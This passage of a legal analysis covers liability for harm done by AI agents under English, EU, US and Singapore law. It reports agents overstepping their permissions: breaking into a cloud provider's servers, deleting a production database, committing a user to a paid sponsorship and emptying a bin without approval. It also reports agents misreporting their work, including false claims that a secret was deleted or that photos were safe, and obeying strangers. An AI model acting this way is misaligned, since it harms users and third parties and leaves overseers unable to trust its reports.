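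To win against Y, the strangers would have to show that an approval check would have stopped the break-in. Alice was asleep and would not have answered, so a check that blocked the agent until she did would have kept it out of Z's servers. To win against the developer, they would have to show that different training would have produced a model that left the servers alone, which is far harder. Some of IMDA's group described finding a fault in a model as close to impossible, because nobody can say exactly how many training examples are enough or how varied they need to be. It is also hard to check whether people labelled all the examples correctly.

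Several companies can each cause the same harm, so a company at fault may not escape liability by blaming the others. If either better training or an approval check would have prevented the break-in, then the developer's failure and Y's failure both pass the "but for" test. In England, the strangers could sue either company for their whole loss, and the two companies could argue later about how to share it. American law varies by state, and in some states a defendant pays only its own share.

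The ordinary test fails in some other situations, and the taskforce's final Statement describes several ways around it:

- *Missing records.* A court can draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep information helped to cause the uncertainty.
- *Experiments.* Experts can run simulations with different inputs or safeguards to see what would probably have happened.
- *Material contribution to damage.* Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, recount the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system. Both carelessly discharge the same amount into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold. Neither discharge alone passes the "but for" test, but a court can hold both operators liable because both contributed.
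- *Material increase in risk.* In *Fairchild* (2002), workers caught a cancer from asbestos after several employers had exposed them to it. Science could not show whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk.

Only the first two are likely to be much help to the people whose data leaked. Their harm came from a single break-in and didn't build up over time like pollution in a river. A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied the *Fairchild* approach outside personal injury, although some lawyers argue that they should.

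Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, is among the optimists who think existing law can cope. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch argues that many scholars treat AI as more exceptional than it is. On this view, AI mostly resembles traditional products, and the law needs targeted changes for very complex systems and for systems that mostly benefit people other than those who run them. Herbosch compares the problem of causation to medical malpractice, where courts have long had to decide cases in which a patient who was already ill may be unable to prove that better treatment would have led to recovery.

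That is a good comparison, but it doesn't always help the victim. Many American states let a patient recover some damages for a lost chance of survival. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to allow this for a man whose doctor's mistake delayed his cancer treatment and reduced his chance of a cure, because that chance was already below half before the mistake. An English claimant who can show only that better training would have made a break-in somewhat less likely could lose in the same way.

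Anat Lior's argument about a self-driving car that runs a red light suggests another way to prove a case. Courts sometimes infer carelessness from an accident that does not ordinarily happen when people take care, if the defendant controlled whatever caused it. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". The inference is easy when a car runs a red light because everyone knows a careful driver would stop. It is harder with Alice's assistant because nobody yet knows how often a carefully built personal assistant will break into a server, and because three parties had some control over hers.

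Courts have occasionally applied the rule to several defendants at once. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had caused it. California's supreme court let him rely on the inference against the doctors and nurses who had looked after him, so they had to explain what had happened. An agent's victims could ask for similar treatment, but the defendants in *Ybarra* were all responsible for an unconscious patient, and the developer and Y have no such relationship with the victims. Lior's approach is more promising when one company makes both the model and the agent, since nobody else had much control over the design.

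So the optimists have the better argument about claims against Y, provided the strangers can show that Y left out an affordable check that would have worked. They then don't need to find a flaw in the model's training. On claims against the developer, the Singapore group's pessimists are more persuasive. Even the UK taskforce accepts, according to the Law Gazette, that "liability gaps" may emerge over causation when autonomous systems make the decisions.

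### Does it matter that nobody foresaw the break-in?

Under the remoteness test, the type of harm must have been foreseeable, but the way it came about need not have been. The standard example is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went to explore, a lamp fell in, and an explosion badly burned one of them. He won because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not foreseeable.

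IMDA's group applied this to a trading agent that causes losses by stealing from other users' accounts. The company running it should have foreseen that a trading agent could cause financial losses, if only through bad trades, even if it never imagined theft. On this approach, an agent's very strange behavior doesn't by itself excuse anyone from liability.

However, courts can draw the line between type and manner in different places. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid at a factory. A splash would have been foreseeable, but instead a chemical reaction in the cover made the liquid erupt a minute or two later and burn a worker. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected the claim, although the worker suffered burns just as the boy in *Hughes* had.

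Both sides would use this flexibility in Alice's case. The strangers would describe their loss as money stolen after a leak of personal data, which is an obvious risk of software that opens private files. Y would describe it as the result of a booking assistant hacking a cloud provider. According to IMDA's paper, a court could arguably regard the hack as an abnormal and disproportionate escalation from everyday tasks. But that mainly concerns how the harm happened, and under *Hughes* it shouldn't defeat the claim by itself.

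Y could also blame the identity thieves, whose crimes came between the leak and the loss. Courts often refuse to hold a careless person responsible for what an independent criminal did next. The argument is weak here because preventing identity theft is one of the main reasons for keeping personal data private.

Some members of the Singapore group went further, arguing that unpredictability is itself foreseeable because everyone who builds, sells or uses an agent knows it may do something unexpected. On their view, a company that gives an agent a web browser and little supervision has chosen to take that risk. Yao credits Lior with a similar argument, that AI's failures to do what people intend are foreseeable as a class even when a particular failure is not.

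This argument works better for duty than for remoteness. If "something unexpected" counts as a foreseeable type of harm, every harm is foreseeable and the remoteness rule no longer limits liability. The group recognised that a court would still need a defined type of harm. The argument would also apply to Alice, because Y had told her that the agent might act unexpectedly. Yao objects that it doesn't show how to divide blame among several parties.

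The strangers may no longer need such a general argument. In July 2026, two months after IMDA published its paper, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. Like Alice's agent, it was pursuing the goal it had been given, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* recounts. A company that releases a browser agent after that incident will have trouble persuading a judge that a break-in was unforeseeable. A company that sold its agent two years earlier, and had no later chance to update it, could argue this more easily.

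The UK taskforce concluded that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places this conclusion in the discussion of causation. It therefore probably means only that an agent's independent decision doesn't automatically break the link between a company's carelessness and the harm, not that the company is liable without fault. Where nobody was at fault and no special rule applies, the taskforce says that the risk "lies where it falls", meaning that the victim bears the loss.

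The wording also helps defendants because it refers to the kind of *act*, whereas the remoteness rule is about the kind of *harm*. Y could accept that data leaks were foreseeable and still argue that hacking was not the kind of act anyone expected from a booking assistant. Defendants can make a similar argument in California, despite AB 316.

Lawyers disagree about whether greater autonomy will help victims. Pinsent Masons reads the Statement to mean that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems do without human input. A&O Shearman stresses the Statement's warning that courts may find it difficult to impose liability at higher levels of autonomy unless they develop the existing rules. Both could be right, because giving an agent more freedom makes its design easier to criticise but also makes particular acts harder to predict.

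### Duties that a company cannot hand over

Victims who are owed a non-delegable duty can avoid part of the argument over fault. Whoever owes such a duty must make sure that *somebody* takes care, so hiring a contractor does not discharge it. Hospitals owe these duties to patients, and employers owe them to staff. The taskforce maintains that nobody can be vicariously liable for software, but its final Statement adds a discussion of non-delegable duties.

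In the taskforce's example, an NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals in England) buys an AI diagnostic tool from a company, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The trust could be liable even if it had taken every reasonable step, and it would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer. This greatly helps the patient, who can sue the trust without first working out how several companies divided the work. As an example of someone with very little control over the risk, Herbosch gives a patient who doesn't know that a hospital is using AI.

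However, Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain that non-delegable duties are rare and that, under the usual test, the contractor must have been negligent. The Statement's example refers to a fault in the tool, so a court may have to decide whether the patient must prove that the developer was careless or only that the tool was defective. Z's customers are unlikely to benefit, because courts have mainly recognised these duties towards people who depend on someone else for their safety, such as patients, prisoners and schoolchildren.

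### Three ways of working with an AI

Yao, at Stanford University, proposes that courts start with how the human and the AI were working together when the harm occurred. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared plans, in which people who act together fit their own plans around each other's. Yao does not claim that software truly shares a plan with anyone, but thinks this helps to show where an agent departed from what its user had agreed to. There are three types of interaction:

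- In *pure tool use*, the person controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings apply.
- In *collaborative planning*, the person and the AI divide the work. Usually the person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. It can also happen the other way round, as when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.
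- In *autonomous drift*, the agent replaces the user's goal with another one. Yao's example, based on allegations in American lawsuits, is a companion chatbot that gradually starts to encourage self-harm although the user never asked for anything of the kind.

When a user and an agent plan together, the agent can pursue the user's goal by a means the user never approved. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, it agreed without his approval to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

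Yao would have a court classify a harmful step by using the agent's log to answer four questions. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? And did the agent take the step without confirmation even though it was high-risk, for instance because it affected outsiders or could not be undone?

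Alice wanted a place in the class. The agent needed her details to book it and broke into Z to get them, so an unbroken chain links her goal to the break-in. The break-in exceeded the agent's permissions and was plainly high-risk. It was therefore collaborative planning with an unauthorised means. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, so Alice would normally not be liable for the method. Responsibility would fall on the company that gave the agent such broad abilities without a confirmation step.

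The four questions would help a judge in some ways. They focus the judge on one step, which is useful when the same agent behaves differently at different times. Yao gives the example of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, which began by pursuing tasks its operator had set and moved towards drift when it turned a rejected contribution into a personal attack. The questions also give a claimant a reason to ask for particular parts of the log.

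The contractor comparison explains why Alice isn't responsible for her agent's method. But a victim can sue a human contractor who does damage and can't sue an agent, and the rule on contractors does not make the manufacturer liable instead. The strangers would still need to show that Y owed them a duty and was careless, so Yao's framework does not strengthen the weakest part of their claim. Yao also refers mostly to "the developer", which doesn't help a victim choose between the company that trained the model and the one that built the agent.

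Drift has a similar problem. Yao would release the user from liability, much as an employer is not liable when an employee goes off on a "frolic" of their own. Yao would instead use product liability to hold the developer strictly liable for selling a system that could depart from the user's goals without checking. If courts accepted that step, victims of drift would not have to prove carelessness, but people harmed by an agent that stuck to its user's goal and used a terrible method, like those whose data leaked, generally still would.

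## When does a harmful agent count as a defective product?

In the European Union, an agent counts as defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. From 9 December 2026, the manufacturer of a defective agent must pay for some kinds of harm even if it took all reasonable care. The victim doesn't need to have a contract with the manufacturer or prove that it owed them a duty of care, which is often the weakest part of a stranger's negligence claim. But the rules cover only injury and damage to private property or private data, while agents that book, buy and publish mostly cause other kinds of harm. In the United States, it is still disputed whether software is a product.

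The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets the European rules and replaces a directive from 1985. Lawyers disagreed about whether the old directive applied to software, so the new one expressly includes it. Software includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud, according to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start) of the final text before publication, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

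### The test of defect

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, so it doesn't matter how trusting the particular victim was. It must look at all the circumstances, and several of those that the Directive lists are important for agents:

- how the manufacturer presented the product, and how people will foreseeably use it;
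- the foreseeable effect of other products that people connect to it;
- its ability to learn or gain new features after it goes on sale;
- safety rules, including those on cybersecurity.

Warnings do little to protect the manufacturer. In IMDA's example of Alice, whose booking assistant broke into a cloud provider, the supplier had warned that its agent might take unexpected actions. But under the recitals, a company cannot make an unsafe product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. A company that designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should also remain liable for harm that behaviour causes, whereas in negligence, unpredictability often helps the defendant.

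A harmful act by an agent doesn't by itself prove that the agent is defective. Suppose an agent tidies people's files a million times and deletes the wrong folder in three cases. With a physical product, a court can often compare the item that failed with others from the same factory, but these three customers had the same software as everyone else. The court would have to decide whether the public may expect no wrong deletions, no more than a careful human assistant would make, or at least a way to recover the files. The last seems the easiest to defend, since ordinary computers have had recycle bins for decades.

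### Who counts as the manufacturer

Anyone who develops a product, or sells it under their own name, is its manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that this includes a company that puts its brand on an agent. The manufacturer of most agents will therefore be the system provider.

The developer of the underlying model can be liable too, as the manufacturer of a component, if the model was defective and made the agent defective. This should hold even if the agent uses the model over the internet, because a digital service counts as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. The victim can sue either company for the whole loss. Neither company can limit what it owes the victim through its terms of use.

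This changes if the user chooses the model. A manufacturer isn't responsible for a component merely because its product can connect to it. Someone who plugs a model into a separate harness at home and is harmed would have to show that the model or the harness was defective.

A deployer that subscribes to another company's agent is not a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the agent and then puts it to use. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) gives the example of a tax adviser, who does not become a manufacturer by drafting letters with ChatGPT. But a business that builds an agent for itself may well be a manufacturer, because the Directive's definition includes people who develop a product "for their own use", and the Directive covers a product's first use in the course of business.

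If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many AI developers are, the victim can also sue whoever imported the product or acts as the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A reseller becomes liable if the victim asks it to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. This rule helps a customer who bought an agent through a reseller, but not a stranger who doesn't know which agent did the damage.

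The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing code on a site such as GitHub isn't commercial by itself. Supplying software becomes commercial if the supplier charges for it or takes users' personal data in exchange, unless the data are used only to improve things like security. A company that builds volunteers' code into a paid agent is liable for defects in that code, but the volunteers aren't. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, doubts that a business could use the exemption for a free tool on its company website, but isn't certain.

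The exemption is important for agents that people run at home, such as OpenClaw. If its developers supplied it non-commercially, a user whose files it deleted could not sue them under the Directive. The user's best hope would be to show that the commercial model OpenClaw was using was defective.

### Which losses count

| Loss | Covered? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes | Includes lost income and medical costs |
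| Psychological harm | Yes | Only if medically recognised |
| Damage to property | Yes | Not the defective product itself, or property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes | Not data used for work, even partly |
| Leaked data | No | Data protection law may apply |
| Pure economic loss | No | |
| Discrimination | No | Equality laws may apply |
| Damage to reputation | No | Defamation law may apply |

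Only human beings can claim, so PocketOS, the company whose production database a coding agent deleted, would get nothing under these rules. The rules also treat property and data differently, which matters to self-employed people. If an agent ruins a laptop that its owner uses both at home and for work, the laptop is covered, but any files on it that the owner used for both are not.

There is no minimum claim, since the old €500 deduction for property damage disappears, and member states may not cap the total.

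The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, which rules out many of the most common complaints about agents. According to ActuIA, the bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses, and the Directive would not change that. Financial loss is covered when it results from a kind of damage that the Directive covers. If a defective agent turns off a family's heating in January and a pipe bursts, the manufacturer owes them the cost of the repair and of a hotel while they wait for it. The manufacturer would owe nothing if the agent had booked them into the wrong hotel, even if the bill were the same, because that loss is purely financial.

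The strangers in IMDA's example would also lose. The agent leaked their data without destroying it, and the thieves then took only money.

### How a claimant gets evidence

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Directive makes this easier in the following way:

1. The claimant starts a case in a national court and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A copy of the instructions, a list of missing files and the agent's own account of what it did might be enough.
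2. The claimant asks the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see a document.
3. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.
4. If the defendant complies, the court must still presume a defect where the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals compare such a malfunction to a glass bottle that explodes.
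5. Once there is a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it.
6. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is so complex, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it is presuming is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

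The court can also require the defendant to present its evidence in an understandable form, even if that means compiling new documents. This matters because the raw record of an agent's work can run to thousands of lines. A claimant harmed by an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. This addresses much of the concern in IMDA's group about the difficulty of finding a fault in a model's training.

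The last presumption will help claimants more in some countries than in others. In Ireland, a claimant in an ordinary civil case already has to show only that their claim is more likely than not to be true, so having to show only that a defect is "likely" may change little. German judges normally have to be convinced, so the new rule gives claimants there less to prove. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although the Directive doesn't expressly let member states vary that threshold.

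The disclosure rule applies only to a defendant in a lawsuit. National law determines whether a claimant can get evidence before the case starts, or from a third party such as a hosting company. Scott Shambaugh therefore could not have used the rule to find out who was running the agent that attacked him.

### The manufacturer's defences

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market, that the defect came from complying with a legal requirement, or that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The last defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates.

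The Directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have fixed a danger with an update and didn't cannot argue that the danger arose later. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a court is more likely to find a duty of care if a company sends safety updates. Under the Directive, a company gains nothing by withholding them, because it loses that argument if it was able to send one.

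The development risk defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time. AI companies will probably raise it when an agent behaves bizarrely. A German case from 1995 suggests the defence should often fail. A reused mineral water bottle with a hairline crack exploded and injured a child, and the bottler said no inspection could have found the crack. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the defence because the industry knew such bottles sometimes exploded, even though it couldn't tell which ones would. Similarly, AI companies know that agents sometimes ignore instructions, but can't predict which task will go wrong.

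Member states can restrict this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes by showing that a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. But the court can reduce the compensation if the victim was careless, for example by failing to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

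### Agents sold before the change

The old directive still applies to products that went on the market before 9 December 2026, including the agents in use today. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the new directive's start date from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December", because the original wording left out products supplied on the 9th.

An update can probably bring an older agent under the new rules if it is a substantial modification. Unless product safety law has its own test, the update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

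An agent that could only draft emails when it went on sale in October 2026 might get an update in March 2027 that lets it send them and delete old ones. The update would create a new hazard, so the new rules should cover the updated agent if the manufacturer had not foreseen the change. If the manufacturer had mentioned the change in its risk assessment, it could argue that the old law still applies. Replacing the agent's model might also bring it under the new rules, since a new model can change what the agent does and how often it goes wrong, but a small bug fix would not. The recitals treat changes that an AI system makes to itself through continuous learning in the same way as updates.

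It is also unclear which date counts when someone subscribes in January 2027 to a cloud agent that other customers have used since 2025. Under EU law, the date that counts for physical goods is when each individual item was first supplied. A cloud service has no individual items, so the two sides could argue for different dates.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

The directive requires member states to change their own laws by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by about August. Another twelve states had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

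Germany has since enacted its law. Januschewsky reports that parliament passed it on 8 October and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament. Other states may also have made progress since the summer.

A victim in a country that misses the deadline cannot sue a company directly under the Directive, because an EU directive doesn't impose duties on private parties by itself. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can. They might be able to read "product" as including software, but they could hardly create a set of new presumptions. The victim may have a claim against the state for missing the deadline, but getting compensation that way is slow.

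### Is software a product in the United States?

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts usually distinguish three kinds of defect. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly fitted brake, and the manufacturer is liable no matter how careful it was. A *design defect* affects every item. In many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Some courts instead consider whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A *failure to warn* means the product lacked reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

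Herbosch explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) that agents' mistakes will mostly count as design defects, because they come from training, not from a faulty part. For design defects, courts usually weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, which is much like deciding whether the company was negligent. For Alice's assistant, the alternative design would be the approval check for high-risk steps. The main advantage over a negligence claim is that injured bystanders can generally sue without showing a special relationship with the manufacturer. But, as in Europe, claimants normally need to have suffered an injury or property damage, so people who lost only money would still get no compensation.

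A claim for failure to warn is more useful to users than to outsiders, such as the gym member whose place the agent cancelled, because a warning on the agent would not have reached them. The warning also has to be specific. "This agent may take unexpected actions" gives a user little to act on, but a user who was never told "This agent may delete files without asking, so keep a back-up" can plausibly say they would have made one. Herbosch adds that some systems are too complex for a warning to convey the risks properly.

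The claimant must first persuade the court that the agent is a product. The American Law Institute's summary of product liability law defines products mainly as tangible goods and excludes services. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the summary's notes mention that many commentators wanted courts to treat software as a product. Courts have ruled both ways. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a man released before trial allegedly murdered a woman's son, and she sued over the software that New Jersey judges used when deciding whom to release. A federal appeals court held that the software was not a product under the state's law.

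In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company that ran Character.AI, its founders and Google after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with the service's chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations. She also let Garcia proceed with the claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

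The ruling is a useful but limited precedent. Conway assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as judges must at that stage, and other courts don't have to follow her. Her distinction between the app and its words should help people harmed by agents, because a company will struggle to present deleting a folder as an expression of ideas. Their losses will be a harder problem, since Garcia's son had died and most people harmed by agents have lost something much smaller. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products.

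### England and Singapore

England's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes manufacturers liable without fault, but the UK Jurisdictional Taskforce thinks the Act is unlikely to cover software on its own. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a smart fridge, which may fall within the Act because the AI is part of a physical object. An agent that runs in a browser probably falls outside it. The Act does cover electricity, but the taskforce rejected the argument that an AI system qualifies just because it delivers its output electrically.

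According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland has to implement the EU Directive although it isn't in the EU. A family in Belfast could therefore have a claim that a family in London lacks. Singapore has no general law of strict product liability, so victims there have to rely mainly on contract, consumer law and negligence.

### Three harms

Suppose a woman in Munich subscribes to an agent that a company launches in January 2027. She asks it to remove duplicate photos from a drive she shares with her brother, and it deletes the originals too, including his. Both can claim, because the Directive protects anyone harmed by a defective product. Deleting originals when asked to delete duplicates is arguably an obvious malfunction, so the court should presume a defect. Such a defect would be expected to cause lost files, so the court should also presume causation. The company could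 try to rebut these presumptions with a log showing that she had approved the full list of deletions.

If she had ignored several reminders to make a back-up, the court could reduce her compensation, but it couldn't reduce her brother's for that reason, because she is a third party in his claim.

The amount may disappoint the family. If a specialist recovers the photos for €900, the company owes €900. If there is a free back-up, the family probably has no loss that the law compensates. If the photos are gone for good, the company could owe little or nothing, because the photos may never have had a market value and German law generally doesn't compensate people for the sentimental value of lost things.

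In London, the woman might use the Consumer Rights Act 2015. It gives consumers a remedy when digital content damages their device or other digital content, if the trader could have prevented this with reasonable care. Her brother has no contract with the company, so he would have to rely on negligence. In the United States, they would first have to argue that the agent is a product and that their files are property, and the company's terms might limit her claim.

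*A lost booking.* The gym member who lost first place on the waiting list has no product liability claim in any of these places. An agent that cancels a stranger's reservation looks fairly clearly defective, but this one injured nobody and damaged no property or private data.

The Directive's list of compensable damage does not include damage to reputation, so the victim of a defamatory post would need a medically recognised psychological injury, such as diagnosed depression. Even then, the company could argue that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper's health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the EU Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

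The victim would do better to criticise the agent's design, for example its ability to publish attacks on named people without anyone's approval. This argument is close to the distinction Conway drew in *Garcia*. It seems persuasive, since publishing is something the agent does, but it is untested in Europe. For most victims of a false post, defamation law is still the better choice.

### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

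One of the main arguments for making manufacturers pay is the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 proposal that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. Herbosch thinks this is generally the company that develops the AI agent or system. The company chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards. Other people can rarely find or repair its mistakes, and it can spread the cost of safety across all its customers.

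Companies that make agents can respond that the harm often comes from how the deployer set the agent up. IMDA's group observed that model developers shape an agent's basic behaviour but know little about how others will use it, while companies further down the chain know more about its use but can change less of its behaviour. The developer of the model behind PocketOS's coding agent could not have known about the token that let the agent delete the database, and PocketOS could presumably have used a token that didn't allow deletion.

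The cheapest precaution depends on how many deployers face the danger. Suppose restricting a token takes each deployer ten minutes, worth $10, and an equally effective safeguard inside the agent would cost its manufacturer $200,000. If 50,000 deployers connect the agent to important databases, their precautions cost $500,000, so the manufacturer should act. If only 500 do, they can protect themselves for $5,000. These figures are invented, and they overstate how well deployers would protect themselves, because some of the 50,000 would forget. Still, the example suggests that manufacturers should deal with common dangers and deployers with unusual ones.

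Herbosch accepts that the developer should not always pay. Users should bear more responsibility the better they can understand the risk. For example, a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should be responsible for the result. The same principle would count against a software company that gives an agent unlimited access, and in favour of Alice.

American juries can divide responsibility between a manufacturer and a user. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided a case about a driver who had switched on Tesla's Autopilot, dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. The jury found the car's design defective and its warnings inadequate, but put two thirds of the blame on the driver, so under Florida law Tesla owed a third of the compensation, or about $43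 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

Under the EU Directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the victim's family full compensation, because the driver's carelessness doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of the money from the driver under national law. The same would apply to the manufacturer of an agent that its deployer had set up badly. This is better for victims because they don't have to work out how much each party contributed to the harm.

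The manufacturer can still avoid paying if it persuades the court that the agent was reasonably safe and that only the set-up was at fault. It will probably try this in almost every case involving a deployer. The argument should succeed when the deployer has done something strange, but it should usually fail when many customers set up the agent the same way, because the court must consider foreseeable uses and connections when deciding how safe the agent ought to have been.

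## What records show what the agent did, and can the victim get them?

The best evidence is usually an audit trail, a chronological record of an agent's instructions, tool calls, approvals and effects. A good one can settle most arguments about what happened, but victims seldom have it. The user, the deployer and several companies may each hold part of it. Few laws require them to keep it for long, and an outsider usually needs a data protection request or a court order to see any of it.

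### What an audit trail should contain

To be useful in a legal dispute, an audit trail needs at least:

- the instruction, and who gave it;
- the exact version of the model, and any standing instructions from the system provider;
- what the agent had permission to do;
- every tool call and its result;
- every approval the agent asked for, what the person saw, and the answer;
- the resulting change, preferably as recorded by the system where it happened.

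Take the woman in Munich whose agent deleted her family's original photos along with the duplicates. An invented log of that morning might look like this:

| Time | Entry | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | User's instruction: "Remove the duplicate photos from the family drive" | Attribution: the agent was doing her task |
| 09:02:11 | Agent version 3.2, on a model dated 4 January | Attribution: whose software it was |
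| 09:02:11 | Permission to read and delete everything on the drive, including her brother's folder | Breach: the access may have been too broad |
| 09:02:40 | Tool call: compare photos. Result: 412 identical pairs | Causation: the mistake came after this step |
| 09:03:05 | Approval asked: "Delete 412 duplicates?" Answer at 09:03:20: yes | Breach: what she agreed to |
| 09:03:21 | Tool call: delete 824 files. Result: 824 deleted | Breach and causation |
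| 09:03:50 | Tool call: empty the drive's bin. No approval asked | Breach and causation |
| 09:03:58 | Storage company's count: 5,210 photos before, 4,386 after | Causation: confirms the loss |
| 09:04:03 | Message to user: "I removed 412 duplicates. Your originals are safe." | Very little |

The woman approved 412 deletions, but the agent carried out 824. A software check comparing the two numbers would have cost almost nothing, so its absence is good evidence of carelessness, or of a defect in a product liability claim. Emptying the bin was the more serious failure because it made permanent a mistake the family could have undone in a minute. It also satisfies the "but for" test, since the family would still have the photos if the agent had left the bin alone. The storage company's count makes it hard to argue that her brother deleted them himself on some other day.

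A less detailed log could change the result. If it contained only "Task: remove duplicates. Approved by user. Status: complete", the company could say that she had agreed to everything.

Yao wants courts to treat this kind of log as the main evidence, because a user's intentions are hard to prove from a vague instruction and nobody can yet interpret a neural network well enough for a trial. Yao also makes logging part of the proposed standard of care for developers, so a company that kept no usable record would already have failed to meet it.

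### Can anyone trust the agent's own account?

The last message in the invented log is false, and real agents have made similar errors. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents on OpenClaw, each with its own virtual machine, stored memory, a chat channel and the ability to run commands. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The study describes eleven failures in detail. It was designed to show that such failures happen, so it doesn't measure how often they do.

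In the first case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret from its owner and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. The researcher kept pressing, and after she confirmed twice, Ash wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the mailbox on the email company's website. The next day Ash wrote "Nuclear options work" in a post it published about the episode.

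When an outsider asked another agent, Jarvis, for everything from the past twelve hours, it listed six emails. When he asked it to check, it produced eighteen. (It should not have given him any, because he wasn't its owner.) A victim who relied on an agent's first answer about what it had done could miss most of the evidence.

The study also shows why a log must record who gave each instruction. The agents obeyed most requests from people who weren't their owners, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. If a log records an instruction but not who gave it, a court could blame the owner for a stranger's request. OpenClaw agents can also edit their own memory files and operating instructions, so those files are not an independent record of what the agents did.

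These were early agents with much faulty software around them, and current ones may report more accurately, but a victim should always try to compare the agent's report with the records of the system it acted on. In the gym case, the victim would check the agent's message to Bird against the gym's booking records.

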